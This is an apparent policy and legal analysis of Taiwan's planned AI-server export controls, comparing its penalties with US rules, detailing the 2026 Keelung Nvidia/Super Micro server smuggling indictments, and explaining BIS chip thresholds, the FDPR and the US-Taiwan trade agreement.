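Suppose a company intentionally sends 50 AI servers to China without a permit after the ministry has listed them. Reports on the Keelung smuggling case, which began with the May detentions, give a rough idea of their value. *毒品案引出「7億AI晶片」走私鏈！美超微遭滲透、美方火速介入，台灣研擬修重法防堵*, a post on the personal blog 彌勒熊電影UDN (2026), valued 50 seized servers at NT$700 million, or NT$14 million each. According to 台灣大紀元's *美超微高階AI伺服器走私鏈曝光 74台運中國撈6.7億*, 74 servers sent to China brought in NT$670 million, or about NT$9 million each. At the lower price, 50 servers would be worth about NT$450 million.

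Neither figure is precise. The blog is a weak source, and the figure in the newspaper's headline may be profit rather than sales, in which case the servers were worth more. But a range of NT$450 million to NT$700 million, or about $14 million to $22 million, is good enough to compare with the fines.

The maximum fine of NT$3 million comes to NT$60,000 per server, or between 0.4% and 0.7% of the cargo's value. If a court fined both an employee and the company the maximum, the total of NT$6 million would still be no more than about 1.3% of that value. Prosecutors could seek more if the company had sent the servers in several consignments, since a court might treat each one as a separate offense.

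Actual fines can be lower still. Global Sanctions puts the fine for a first violation of Taiwan's controls on Russia and Belarus at NT$1 million. That would be less than 0.15% of the value of a NT$700 million cargo.

Article 58 of the Criminal Code lets a court raise the fine above the NT$3 million limit if the offender gained more than that from the crime, up to the amount of the gain. If the company made NT$50 million from the sale, its fine could in principle reach NT$50 million. The Administrative Penalty Act gives agencies a similar power, so the trade agency may already be able to impose more than NT$3 million on a very profitable shipment.

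Article 38-1 of the Criminal Code also requires courts to confiscate what an offender gained from a crime, and allows them to confiscate what a company gained from an employee's offense. If the money is gone, the court can order payment of an equal amount. The government's explanatory notes, issued when it introduced the rule, said courts should not deduct the offender's costs. On that approach, a company that sold the servers for NT$700 million could lose the full amount and not just its profit, although judges may reduce the sum if it would be too harsh.

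Confiscation could therefore cost a smuggler a hundred times more than the ordinary fine, but it is less certain in practice. Investigators have to find the money or other assets to take in its place, and a buyer can pay into an account abroad. The Gigaipc judgment offers little guidance because its discussion of confiscation covers only the papers and devices that investigators had seized, none of which the court took. The DPP's proposal to require confiscation of illegal profits would overlap with the Criminal Code, but it might lead judges and prosecutors to give confiscation more attention in export cases.

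A conviction would not necessarily lead to prison. When a crime carries a maximum of five years or less, Taiwanese courts can let a person sentenced to six months or less pay a fine instead, at up to NT$3,000 a day. At the maximum rate, a six-month sentence would cost about NT$550,000. Article 27 falls just within the five-year limit, but the ten-year maximum in the DPP's bill would exceed it.

Taiwan can punish other technology crimes much more severely. IntelliNews' *Taiwan curbs advanced AI chip trade with China* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a court sentenced an engineer at the equipment maker Tokyo Electron to ten years for industrial espionage against TSMC. That is twice the maximum term for a single offense under Article 27.

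### How American penalties compare

The main American law on dual-use exports, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, is much harsher. It allows up to 20 years in prison for an individual who willfully breaks the rules, and a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation.

BIS, the Commerce Department agency that enforces US export controls, can also impose a civil penalty without a criminal trial. The maximum per violation is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For the 50 servers, twice the value would be about $28 million to $43 million. BIS generally does not have to prove that the company meant to break the law.

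The table compares the penalties for the 50-server shipment, excluding confiscation and any increase in a Taiwanese fine to match the offender's gain. The column for the present rules assumes the servers are already SHTC.

| | Taiwan, present rules | Taiwan, under the plan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest prison term | None | 5 years | 20 years |
| Largest fine | NT$3 million ($92,500) | NT$3 million each for the employee and the company ($185,000 in total) | $1 million criminal fine per violation; civil penalty of about $28 million to $43 million |
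| Right to export | Agency may suspend or end it | Agency must suspend or end it | BIS may deny it |

The biggest difference is that the American civil penalty rises with the value of the goods. Taiwan's basic fine has the same limit for one server as for a thousand, so it matters less the larger the shipment.

A Taiwanese company whose shipment broke both Taiwanese and US rules could face penalties in both countries. A US judge could impose a prison term only after prosecutors got the individual defendant into a US court, while Taiwanese prosecutors can charge a suspect who has never left Taiwan.

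## The Keelung case and the limits of charging false documents

Taiwanese prosecutors had no export offense to charge when they brought their first case over AI chip smuggling. On August 24, 2026, the Keelung District Prosecutors' Office indicted eight people over an order for 130 Super Micro servers containing Nvidia B300 chips, and a ninth person in a related case. Prosecutors say 74 of the servers reached China. The main charges are breach of trust and forging documents.

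### The seizure and first detentions in May

The case grew out of a drug investigation, according to *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億*, a story on the broadcaster SETN's website. That may be why the coast guard, not the trade agency, carried out the searches.

On May 20 a Keelung coast guard unit searched 12 locations in northern and central Taiwan, including the homes and offices of three men surnamed You, Wang and Chen. Investigators seized 50 AI servers, along with phones, computers, account books, luxury cars and NT$9 million, according to *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong* from Focus Taiwan, the Central News Agency's English service. The next day a court ordered the three men held incommunicado. It found reason to suspect them of forgery and other crimes, and a risk that they would flee or tamper with evidence.

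Prosecutors said the men had bought dozens of servers in Taiwan to ship to Hong Kong by sea, and had given a false description and destination for them on the export declaration. They said the declared destination was a country in Northeast Asia, but did not name Japan. They believed that more than ten servers, worth about NT$10 million each, had already reached Hong Kong through a third location. They did not yet know whether those servers had gone on to mainland China.

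The prosecutors' statement mentioned US rules only as background. According to the Taipei Times article *Prosecutors seek to detain trio over AI chip smuggling* (2026), the office said the men "fully knew" that the United States strictly regulated sales of the servers, and that it suspected them of offenses including forgery under Taiwan's Criminal Code. The US controls gave the men a reason to lie about the shipment, and prosecutors suspected them of a crime because of that lie.

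### The searches in June and July

Investigators searched another 12 locations on June 29 and questioned six people, TechNews reported. The Central News Agency story *輝達晶片伺服器銷中港澳 檢搜美超微等3公司聲押3人* (王, 2026) reported that they searched Super Micro's Asia-Pacific headquarters in New Taipei and two companies listed in Taiwan: Albatron Technology, which distributes Super Micro's servers, and Chief Telecom, which rents out data center space. Early the next morning, prosecutors asked a court to detain three of the six. Chen (2026) was more cautious in *Taiwan reportedly expands AI server smuggling probe, searches Supermicro and listed firms*, an article in the trade newspaper DIGITIMES, writing only that the raids had "reportedly" targeted Super Micro's branch.

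On July 2, Super Micro denied the reported search of its Taiwan office, according to Focus Taiwan's *Supermicro says Taiwan office not raided, cooperating with export probe* (2026). TechNews reported that the company said no government agency had searched the office and that the week's events reflected its continuing cooperation with the Taiwanese authorities. Reporters may have mistaken a voluntary handover of material for a search, but that is a guess. The reported search remains disputed, although prosecutors later charged two people who had worked at the office.

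In the third round of searches, on July 24, investigators questioned an Nvidia manager surnamed Chang and searched the manager's home and workplace. Prosecutors announced Chang's detention four days later, TechNews reported. TVBS's *輝達晶片伺服器銷中案第3波搜索 輝達經理遭收押* (2026) reported that seven suspects were in custody.

### Eight defendants or nine

News reports of the August indictments counted either eight or nine defendants, depending on whether they included the related case. Prosecutors charged eight people over the server exports and a ninth over money allegedly siphoned from a distributor, according to their statement as reported by the Taipei Times (2026). Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) identifies all nine by surname and employer. The table shows who faces which charges.

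| Defendant | Position | Breach of trust and forgery | Aggravated breach of trust (related case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang | Distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office | Yes | No |
| Lin | Sales manager at Super Micro's Taiwan branch | Yes | Yes |
| Wang | Sales manager at Super Micro's Taiwan branch | Yes | No |
| Lu | Chief executive of Albatron | Yes | Yes |
| Tsai | Project manager at Chief Telecom | Yes | No |
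| Yu | Head of Chance See International, a customs broker | Yes | No |
| Wang | Head of Long Wins, a trading company | Yes | No |
| Chen | President of Flying Tiger Technology, a server seller | Yes | No |
| Ho | Head of Quintai Electronics | No | Yes |

The three men detained in May are probably the customs broker, the head of Long Wins and the president of Flying Tiger. Their surnames match, since "You" and "Yu" are spellings of the same Chinese name. A tenth person, also surnamed Chen, was in charge of Flying Tiger. In August, the authorities were still looking for this second Chen and had not filed an indictment.

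The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026) calls this the first known criminal case against an Nvidia employee over AI chip smuggling. TaiwanPlus' *Nvidia Manager Among Nine Indicted Over China Chip Sales* wrongly lists "illegal exports" among the charges.

### What prosecutors allege

Nvidia and Super Micro sell B300 servers only to buyers on an approved list. A buyer must document who will use the servers and for what, and may not resell them. For orders of more than eight servers, staff from the two companies must also visit the site where the buyer plans to install them.

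Prosecutors say that in February 2025 the two Chens at Flying Tiger, who had obtained a place on the approved list, set out to resell AI servers at a profit. Prosecutors have not disclosed how they obtained that place. The company ordered 130 servers and declared itself the end user, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*. It placed the order through Albatron. According to the paperwork, the servers would stay in Taiwan, in space rented at a data center.

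That data center belonged to Chief Telecom, and prosecutors say it had neither the electricity nor the bandwidth for 130 such machines. They allege that the defendants knew this and hid it, and that Chang asked Nvidia to approve the order on the basis that the required checks were complete. Super Micro then agreed to the sale.

Prosecutors divide what followed into three deals:

- In the first deal, Flying Tiger received two servers. When the original buyer could not pay, Lu allegedly introduced a buyer in China.
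- The second deal was for 64 servers and another Chinese buyer. Prosecutors say that Wang of Super Micro told Wang of Long Wins about the servers, and that Lu then received the new buyer's details. Wang of Super Micro allegedly let Lin know about the illegal sale and agreed to share the proceeds.
- The third deal covered the remaining 64 servers. Eight reached Chinese buyers, and the authorities in Taiwan seized the other 56.

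These figures add up to the 74 delivered and 56 stopped servers in the prosecutors' statement. Of the 74, 50 went through Indonesia, 16 went directly to China, and eight went to Japan and then Hong Kong before they reached the mainland, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), an Associated Press report. The August total of 56 seized servers replaces the figure of 50 from May. Those 56 were on their way to a company in Japan when customs officers noticed irregularities, according to the Taipei Times.

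Japan therefore accounts for only a small share of the servers that got through, although it was the route that drew attention in May. More than two-thirds went through Indonesia. The 16 direct shipments are perhaps more surprising, because they apparently went from Taiwan to China without passing through a third country.

Prosecutors say the fugitive Chen received more than $21.2 million in illicit proceeds from the 74 servers. That is about $286,000 per server, not far below the $312,500 prosecutors said each was worth in May. The $21.2 million may therefore be closer to the total the buyers paid than to Flying Tiger's profit.

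In the related case, Ho, a friend of Lin, allegedly gave Lu four false invoices to disguise where the proceeds were going. Albatron lost about NT$39 million ($1.2 million) in assets as a result.

### The companies' responses and the state of the trial

Prosecutors have charged individuals but none of the companies. They said in a statement that Nvidia and Super Micro have "rigorous internal control procedures" and that the defendants knew this, which treats the two companies more as victims than suspects.

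Nvidia said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities to help resolve the allegations as quickly as possible. Super Micro said the two people from its branch were former employees and that its own cooperation with the authorities had led to their arrests. Days before the indictments, it disclosed that it had dismissed several employees after an internal investigation into smuggling in the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced a separate case over diverted servers.

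Reports of the sentences prosecutors want differ but can be reconciled. *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026), an AFP report in the Korea Times, says that prosecutors were seeking up to five years for seven defendants and more lenient sentences for two who had confessed and cooperated. The Associated Press reported that prosecutors wanted the full five years for four people, including Chang, whom they called the "key figure" in releasing the chips and accused of showing a poor attitude afterwards. Both reports can be true if prosecutors want less than five years for the other three of the seven. TaiwanPlus gives a maximum of six years, presumably because it includes the related case.

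The court had apparently not reached a verdict by mid-November, as on November 16 SETN still described the nine as indicted. SETN also mentioned a foreign media report that Nvidia had privately asked Taiwanese officials for help and expressed concern about the case. The prosecutors' office said it knew nothing about that. Until the court rules, the claims about what the defendants did and knew remain allegations.

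### Why the charges rest on false documents

Under Taiwan's Criminal Code, forging a private document usually means making it in someone else's name without permission, and carries up to five years in prison. A person who signs a false statement in their own name has generally not committed forgery. But Article 215 makes it a crime to knowingly enter false information in a document produced in the course of business, if the falsehood could harm the public or another person. The maximum sentence is three years, and using such a document carries the same penalty.

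Most reports of the indictments use only the word "forgery." The alleged conduct fits Article 215 better, since Flying Tiger declared itself the end user under its own name. TVBS's July story also carried the Chinese term for false entries as a keyword. If Article 215 is the charge, a five-year sentence would have to come from the breach of trust charge or from adding up several counts.

Breach of trust applies to people who manage someone else's affairs. Prosecutors have to prove that the person acted against their duties, meant to gain unlawfully or to harm the person or company they worked for, and caused that person or company a loss of property or other interests. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. An Nvidia manager who vouched for an order knowing that the checks were false would be an obvious candidate for this charge. The customs broker had no such duty to Nvidia or Super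 Micro, but the Criminal Code lets courts convict outsiders who knowingly take part in the crime and give them a lighter sentence.

The defense may well argue that nobody suffered a loss. Super Micro agreed to sell the servers and, unless someone failed to pay, received the agreed price. Prosecutors would then have to point to other harm, such as legal exposure in the United States or the cost of tighter checks. Their August statement accused the defendants of "increasing corporate compliance costs." It also said they had damaged Taiwan's international image, which may matter for sentencing but is not a loss to an employer.

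These offenses fit the Keelung allegations because the buyers supposedly had to deceive their suppliers to get the servers. They would not fit every sale that breaks American rules. Suppose a trader in Taipei buys ten used AI servers from an owner who asks no questions and exports them to a customer in Shenzhen under an accurate customs declaration. If the trader lacks the required US license, the export breaks American rules, but no document is false and nobody has betrayed an employer, so a Taiwanese prosecutor would have little to charge.

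Breach of trust would also be hard to prove against a company whose management chose to sell to China, because the employees who arranged the sale would be following instructions. A false end-user statement might still be a crime, but only if the company had made one. A buyer who planned to use servers in Taiwan but decided a year later to resell them would not have lied at the time of purchase.

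Taiwan's present approach therefore depends on how much information suppliers require from customers. Nvidia and Super Micro demand end-user documents largely because of American export controls, and customers' answers formed much of the Keelung prosecutors' case. If a supplier required less documentation, investigators would have fewer false statements to find. Even in the Keelung case, investigators carried out three rounds of searches before prosecutors were ready to indict.

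The heaviest penalty in the case comes from Taiwan's Securities and Exchange Act and is unrelated to the chips. The act sets a prison term of three to ten years for a manager of a public company who causes it a loss of NT$5 million or more through breach of trust. Lin, Lu and Ho could face that term over the NT$39 million from Albatron. For anyone involved in sending 74 AI servers to China, a single count of breach of trust or forgery carries at most five years.

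### What the planned offense would have covered

The planned listing cannot apply to past shipments. But suppose Article 27 of the Foreign Trade Act had already covered AI servers bound for China.

The exports of the 16 servers that went directly to China would have been the simplest to prosecute, because no intermediate stop could put their destination in doubt. The defendants' statements to Nvidia would have helped prove intent, but the offense would not have depended on them.

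Under the Taiwan High Court's interpretation in the Gigaipc case, Article 27 would probably also have covered the 58 servers that went through Indonesia or Japan, but prosecutors would have had to prove that China was the destination when each batch left Taiwan. They say that in the first two deals, the defendants found Chinese buyers before the servers went abroad, which would support that if the evidence confirms it.

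The new offense might have added nothing for the 56 servers that customs stopped, which were 43% of the order, because Article 27 does not cover attempts. The document charges would have been more useful for these servers, because a false business record can be a crime as soon as someone makes it, whether or not the goods leave port. Breach of trust also covers attempts. Prosecutors would probably have charged the old offenses alongside the new one.

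Chen of Flying Tiger, Wang of Long Wins and the customs broker Yu would have been the most exposed defendants, because their companies bought, traded or shipped the goods. Lu allegedly found a Chinese buyer, and the two Super Micro managers allegedly knew about the sale and expected a share of the money. A court that accepted these allegations could treat those three as taking part in the export, even though none of them personally sent anything abroad.

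Chang and Tsai would have been harder to convict. They allegedly helped get approval for a sale that took place inside Taiwan. Under the present charges, prosecutors may only need to show that Chang knew the checks were incomplete, but under Article 27 they would also have had to prove that Chang knew, or at least foresaw and accepted, that the servers were going to China. A manager who thought Flying Tiger would resell them to another Taiwanese company could be guilty of breach of trust but not of the export offense. Ho's alleged invoices concerned the money and would have remained a separate case.

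The longest prison term for the exports would have stayed at five years, but a court could also have fined any company that failed to supervise its staff. Nvidia and Super Micro could have cited the prosecutors' praise for their controls in their defense. Albatron would have had more trouble defending itself. SETN reported that the Taipei Exchange, where Albatron's shares trade, fined the company NT$1 million on September 11 for major deficiencies in how it designed and carried out its sales and purchasing controls.

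## The American rules Taiwan intends to match

The servers in the Keelung case needed US licenses to go to China, even if they had never been in the United States. BIS requires a license to send China any sufficiently powerful AI chip, or any computer containing one, including hardware that foreign factories make with American technology. The American rules cover more countries and buyers than Taiwan's plan does, and BIS has changed them twice in 2026, so it matters how closely Taiwan follows them.

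### How BIS measures a chip

BIS sorts controlled goods into numbered categories. It created category 3A090 for advanced chips in October 2022, when *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) imposed controls on these chips and on computers that contain them. The original test for whether a chip belonged in the category also included how fast it could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections. BIS dropped that part of the test a year later in a rule also called *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

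The test now uses two numbers, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formulas:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is most of the work in training or running an AI model. Manufacturers count each one as two operations in their datasheets, so TPP is normally the datasheet speed multiplied by the bit length.

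The bit length is the number of binary digits in each input. Chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers, and multiplying the speed by the bit length makes the results comparable. BIS gives the example of a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. Either way, its TPP is 4,800. If the formats give different results, the highest one counts. BIS ignores the faster speeds that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros.

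The applicable die area is the area, in square millimeters, of the chip's processing silicon that was made using a modern process with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors. Performance density matters because a buyer could otherwise get around a limit on TPP by combining many small, efficient chips.

A chip falls into one of two groups if it meets any of these tests:

| Group | TPP | Performance density |
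|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800, which keeps many gaming processors out of the category. Exporters need a license to send chips in either group to China, but an exception sometimes lets them send data center chips from the lower group without one.

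### Two chips on either side of the line

The table applies the formulas to the B300 and to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. The speeds come from Nvidia's specifications and press reports about the H20, and the die areas are approximate.

| | B300 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 15,000 trillion at 4 bits | 296 trillion at 8 bits |
| TPP | 15,000 × 4 = 60,000 | 296 × 8 = 2,368 |
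| Die area | 1,600 mm² | 814 mm² |
| Performance density | 60,000 ÷ 1,600 = 37.5 | 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9 |
| Result | 3A090.a | Outside both groups |

The B300's TPP is more than 12 times the 4,800 threshold. Nvidia rates the version in some eight-chip servers about 10% lower, which is still far above the threshold.

The H20 misses the 2,400 threshold by 32 points, or just over 1%. Its density is well above the required 1.6, so a slightly faster version would have fallen under 3A090.b. The H20 also does not meet that group's other test, which requires a density of 3.2.

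Under these formulas, the H20 needs no license for export to China. But in April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the chip needed one anyway, because of the speed of its memory and of its connections to other chips. Nvidia disclosed this in a securities filing. The requirement is not part of category 3A090, so a Taiwanese list that copied the published thresholds would not cover the H20.

### From the chip to the server

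BIS has a separate category, 4A090, for computers that contain these chips. Some servers belong in other categories because of features such as encryption, so in 2023 BIS added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine categories to cover products with advanced chips inside.

BIS applies these categories based on the performance of each chip, not the combined performance of all the chips in a server, so one B300 is enough to put a server on the list, but eight H20s are not. A separate rule restricts goods intended for supercomputers in China, and it can affect large installations of weaker chips.

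The American list covers both the chip and the finished computer. Taiwan could do the same by listing servers that contain a chip above a performance threshold, without writing a separate performance test for servers.

### How the FDPR covers a server made in Taiwan

Suppose a Taiwanese company assembles a server with eight B300 chips and sells it to a company in Shanghai. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* contains several versions of the FDPR, including one for advanced computing. It applies to the sale as follows:

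1. **The goods are on the list.** The B300 belongs to 3A090.a, and the server is also listed because it contains B300s.
2. **American technology helped make them.** A product qualifies if it comes directly from certain US technology or software. It also qualifies if the factory that made it, or an essential piece of equipment there, comes from such technology. TSMC uses American chipmaking machines, so the B300 qualifies. The server can qualify separately, for example if the assembler works from Nvidia's technical designs.
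3. **The destination is covered.** The rule once applied mainly to goods going to certain countries or to companies headquartered in them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it now applies worldwide.
4. **The sale needs a license.** American rules can cover a product without requiring a license for every sale. A sale to an ordinary Japanese company usually needs none, but a sale to Shanghai does.

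The Taiwanese company must therefore apply to BIS even though it is not American and is not shipping from the United States. BIS would start from a presumption of denial for a B300 server, meaning it expects to refuse unless there is a strong reason not to.

### Why Washington still needs Taiwan

American investigators have no police powers in Taiwan. They can ask for documents and follow payments through American banks, but they cannot search a warehouse in Keelung or stop a container at the port. In the Keelung case, Taiwan's coast guard and customs officers did that work.

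The United States also has no extradition treaty with Taiwan. The two sides signed an agreement in 2002 to help each other with criminal evidence, but that does not oblige Taiwan to hand over a suspect.

BIS has more power over large companies than small ones. It can cut a company off from American goods or put it on the US Entity List, its list of restricted foreign buyers, and a server maker that depends on Nvidia would struggle to survive either penalty. A small trading company set up for one deal has much less to lose. A Taiwanese export offense would therefore help Washington most against smugglers of this kind.

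### Which chips Washington licenses for China

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed its policy by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is how fast the processor can exchange data with its memory.

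Nvidia's H200 qualifies. It performs 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, and its memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second. The B300 exceeds the limits on both measures.

"The US threshold" that Taiwan would use could now mean either of two figures. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a license for China, and one at 21,000 or more is not eligible for the easier review. TrendForce's *Taiwan Reportedly Mulls Tighter AI Chip Export Rules on China Beyond Huawei* (2026) mentions the 21,000 figure when explaining Taiwan's possible limits, but neither the ministry nor Bloomberg's sources have said which one Taiwan would use.

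Applicants must meet several conditions to get the easier review:

- They must show that sales to China would not delay American customers' orders or take up factory capacity needed for them.
- The total processing performance of the exported chips cannot exceed half that of the same model shipped to customers in the United States.
- The chips must not be for military use, and the recipient must screen anyone who would use them remotely.
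- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample before export.

The last condition requires chips made in Taiwan to be shipped to the United States first. The day after BIS issued the rule, President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of many such chips. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) says exporters would presumably have to pay the tariff when they bring chips in for testing. In December 2025, Trump had announced that the government would receive 25% of the proceeds from sales to China.

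The new policy applies only to exports from the United States. BIS still applies a presumption of denial to applications to send H200s to China directly from Taiwan or any other foreign country.

### Licenses and actual sales

BIS has approved far more chips than companies appear to have delivered. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes licensing records that a House committee released in November. Companies had applied to sell 3.4 million chips, and BIS approved more than 879,000 from Nvidia and AMD between December 2025 and May 2026. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could each buy 75,000 Nvidia chips. The records, dated May 11, list the approved transactions as not shipped.

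In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China's government was also limiting H200 imports. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the government had since allowed some deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under its own import licenses, but required each company to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland.

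Sales then picked up briefly. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on October 25. At an assumed price of $25,000 per chip, that would be fewer than 100,000 chips. On November 17 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping these products, according to a Reuters story carried by Ya Libnan, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

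The January policy remains in effect despite Nvidia's decision. BIS can still license H200 exports to China, and Nvidia or AMD could still try to sell chips there under the policy.

### What changed in November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, tightened other parts of the system. It is an "interim final rule," which is binding as soon as it takes effect. Some Taiwanese news coverage has mistakenly called it a draft. BIS can still revise the rule in response to public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

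The rule deals partly with companies that rent computing power instead of buying chips. BIS had decided in 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore use chips in a Malaysian data center that it could not have bought for a data center in Shanghai.

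Suppliers now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. That equals 200 B300 chips, or 25 servers with eight chips each. If the 74 servers in the Keelung case also had eight chips each, their total would be almost three times the limit. Data centers that were already providing this much computing power have 90 days to get a license. The requirement does not cover commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online stores use to suggest products.

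BIS also began requiring licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even for genuine customers, because it considered the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. Taiwanese prosecutors say 50 of the Keelung servers went through Indonesia. The new requirement does not cover shipments to Taiwan or Japan.

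Another change affects chip manufacturers such as TSMC, which already had to presume that an advanced chip was a controlled data center chip unless they could show otherwise, for example with a statement from an approved designer. BIS has now given them fewer ways to show this when the designer is in a country where AI chip exports require a license. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to get a powerful chip made in Taiwan by understating the chip's performance.

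In the rule, BIS also warned other governments that it would look for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, and that it might restrict imports from them, require more licenses or downgrade their status in the American system. The warning gives Taiwan another reason to carry out its plan, which it had announced a month before the rule appeared.

### What matching could mean

Reports that Taiwan will match American controls could mean four things. The simplest is that Taiwan would control the same items. The ministry could copy the chip thresholds in 3A090 and include computers that contain those chips. The June report that Taiwan was likely to use a performance threshold supports this reading. Even then, Taiwan would have to decide whether to include the lower group, 3A090.b, and chips such as the H20 that Washington controls by letter.

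Taiwan could also match the destinations that the American rules cover. Kung spoke only of shipments to China, whereas the United States requires licenses for dozens of countries, including the five it added in November. Under Taiwan's plan, an unauthorized export to a genuine buyer in Indonesia would not be a crime. The American rules also treat Hong Kong as part of China and cover Macau, so Taiwan would have to include both to match them.

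Matching the US rules on buyers would be a bigger change. Those rules require a license to sell a server to a Chinese company's data center in Japan because the company is headquartered in China. Taiwan's offense depends on the destination, so it would not cover that sale even if the buyer were on Taiwan's Entity list. To cover it, the legislature would probably have to amend the Foreign Trade Act. Taiwan would also need new rules to cover Chinese customers who rent computing power from a Japanese company.

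Taiwan could match the American rules most closely by granting a permit whenever BIS grants a license and refusing one whenever BIS refuses. This would be convenient for exporters, but Taiwan would be adopting decisions made for American reasons. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Under this policy, Taiwan would have had to follow those approvals without taking part in them.

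The ministry reportedly plans to align with the FDPR, but it is unclear which of these it has in mind. Washington needs the FDPR because many of the goods it wants to control are made in other countries. Taiwan already has authority over everything that leaves its own ports, so it would need its own FDPR only to control goods made elsewhere with Taiwanese technology, such as servers that a Taiwanese company assembles in Mexico. Nothing public suggests that it plans to control such goods.

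Taiwan more likely plans to control exports of the goods that the FDPR already covers, which would fit the aim of preventing transshipment that Chuang reported. The available evidence suggests that the controls would cover the same kinds of chips and servers, with China as the main destination. It does not show that Taiwan intends to copy the American rules on Chinese-owned buyers or follow each American licensing decision.

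### An H200 that Washington has licensed

Whether Taiwan matches only the items on the American control list or also American licensing decisions would matter most for an H200 that BIS allows a Chinese company to buy. Suppose Taiwan has listed every chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, a laboratory in the United States tests it, and Nvidia exports it from there to Tencent in China.

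The chip leaves Taiwan for the United States, which is not a restricted region. But under the High Court's reasoning in the Gigaipc case, someone who sends an H200 there knowing it will go on to Tencent may be exporting it to China. Gigaipc hid the destination and Nvidia would not, but disclosing the destination does not remove the need for a permit. The exporter might therefore commit a crime in Taiwan by carrying out a sale that Washington had approved.

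The risk would be smaller if Nvidia first added the chips to its general stock in the United States and only later chose which ones to send to China, because nobody in Taiwan would know that a particular shipment was for Tencent.

The ministry could avoid the problem by listing only chips above the limits for the easier American review. The H200 would then need no permit under the new controls. But a smuggler could also send H200s directly from Taiwan to China without committing the new offense, even though BIS would almost certainly have refused to license the shipment.

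A better solution would be to list the H200 and accept a US license as grounds for a Taiwanese permit. The ministry already requires approval to re-export some imported goods, and it could extend that requirement to American-designed chips made in Taiwan. An exporter who shipped the chips without a US license would then risk prison.

If officials could refuse such a permit on national security grounds, Taiwan could block some chip sales that Washington wanted to allow. If they could not, the ministry would have to respond quickly when American policy changed. The January and November rules both took effect the day BIS published them, while the ministry allowed 60 days for comments on its 2025 additions.

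## What Taiwan promised in its trade agreement with the United States

In the ART, which the two sides signed on February 12, 2026, Taiwan promised to align its export controls with American ones and to prosecute violations. The agreement is not in force, and by late November Taiwan's government had not yet sent it to the legislature. A separate memorandum of understanding (MOU) from January covers investment and chip tariffs.

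### The January memorandum

The United States does not formally recognize Taiwan, so the two sides sign agreements through the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO), which serve as unofficial embassies. They signed the MOU on January 15. The law firm Thompson Hine noted in *U.S. and Taiwan Sign Agreement on Trade & Investment* (2026) that the full text was not yet public, but the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* lists the main terms.

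Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in chips, energy and AI in the United States. Taiwan will also provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees to support further investment. It will have to pay out on those guarantees only if borrowers fail to repay, so the two figures do not add up to $500 billion of Taiwanese spending.

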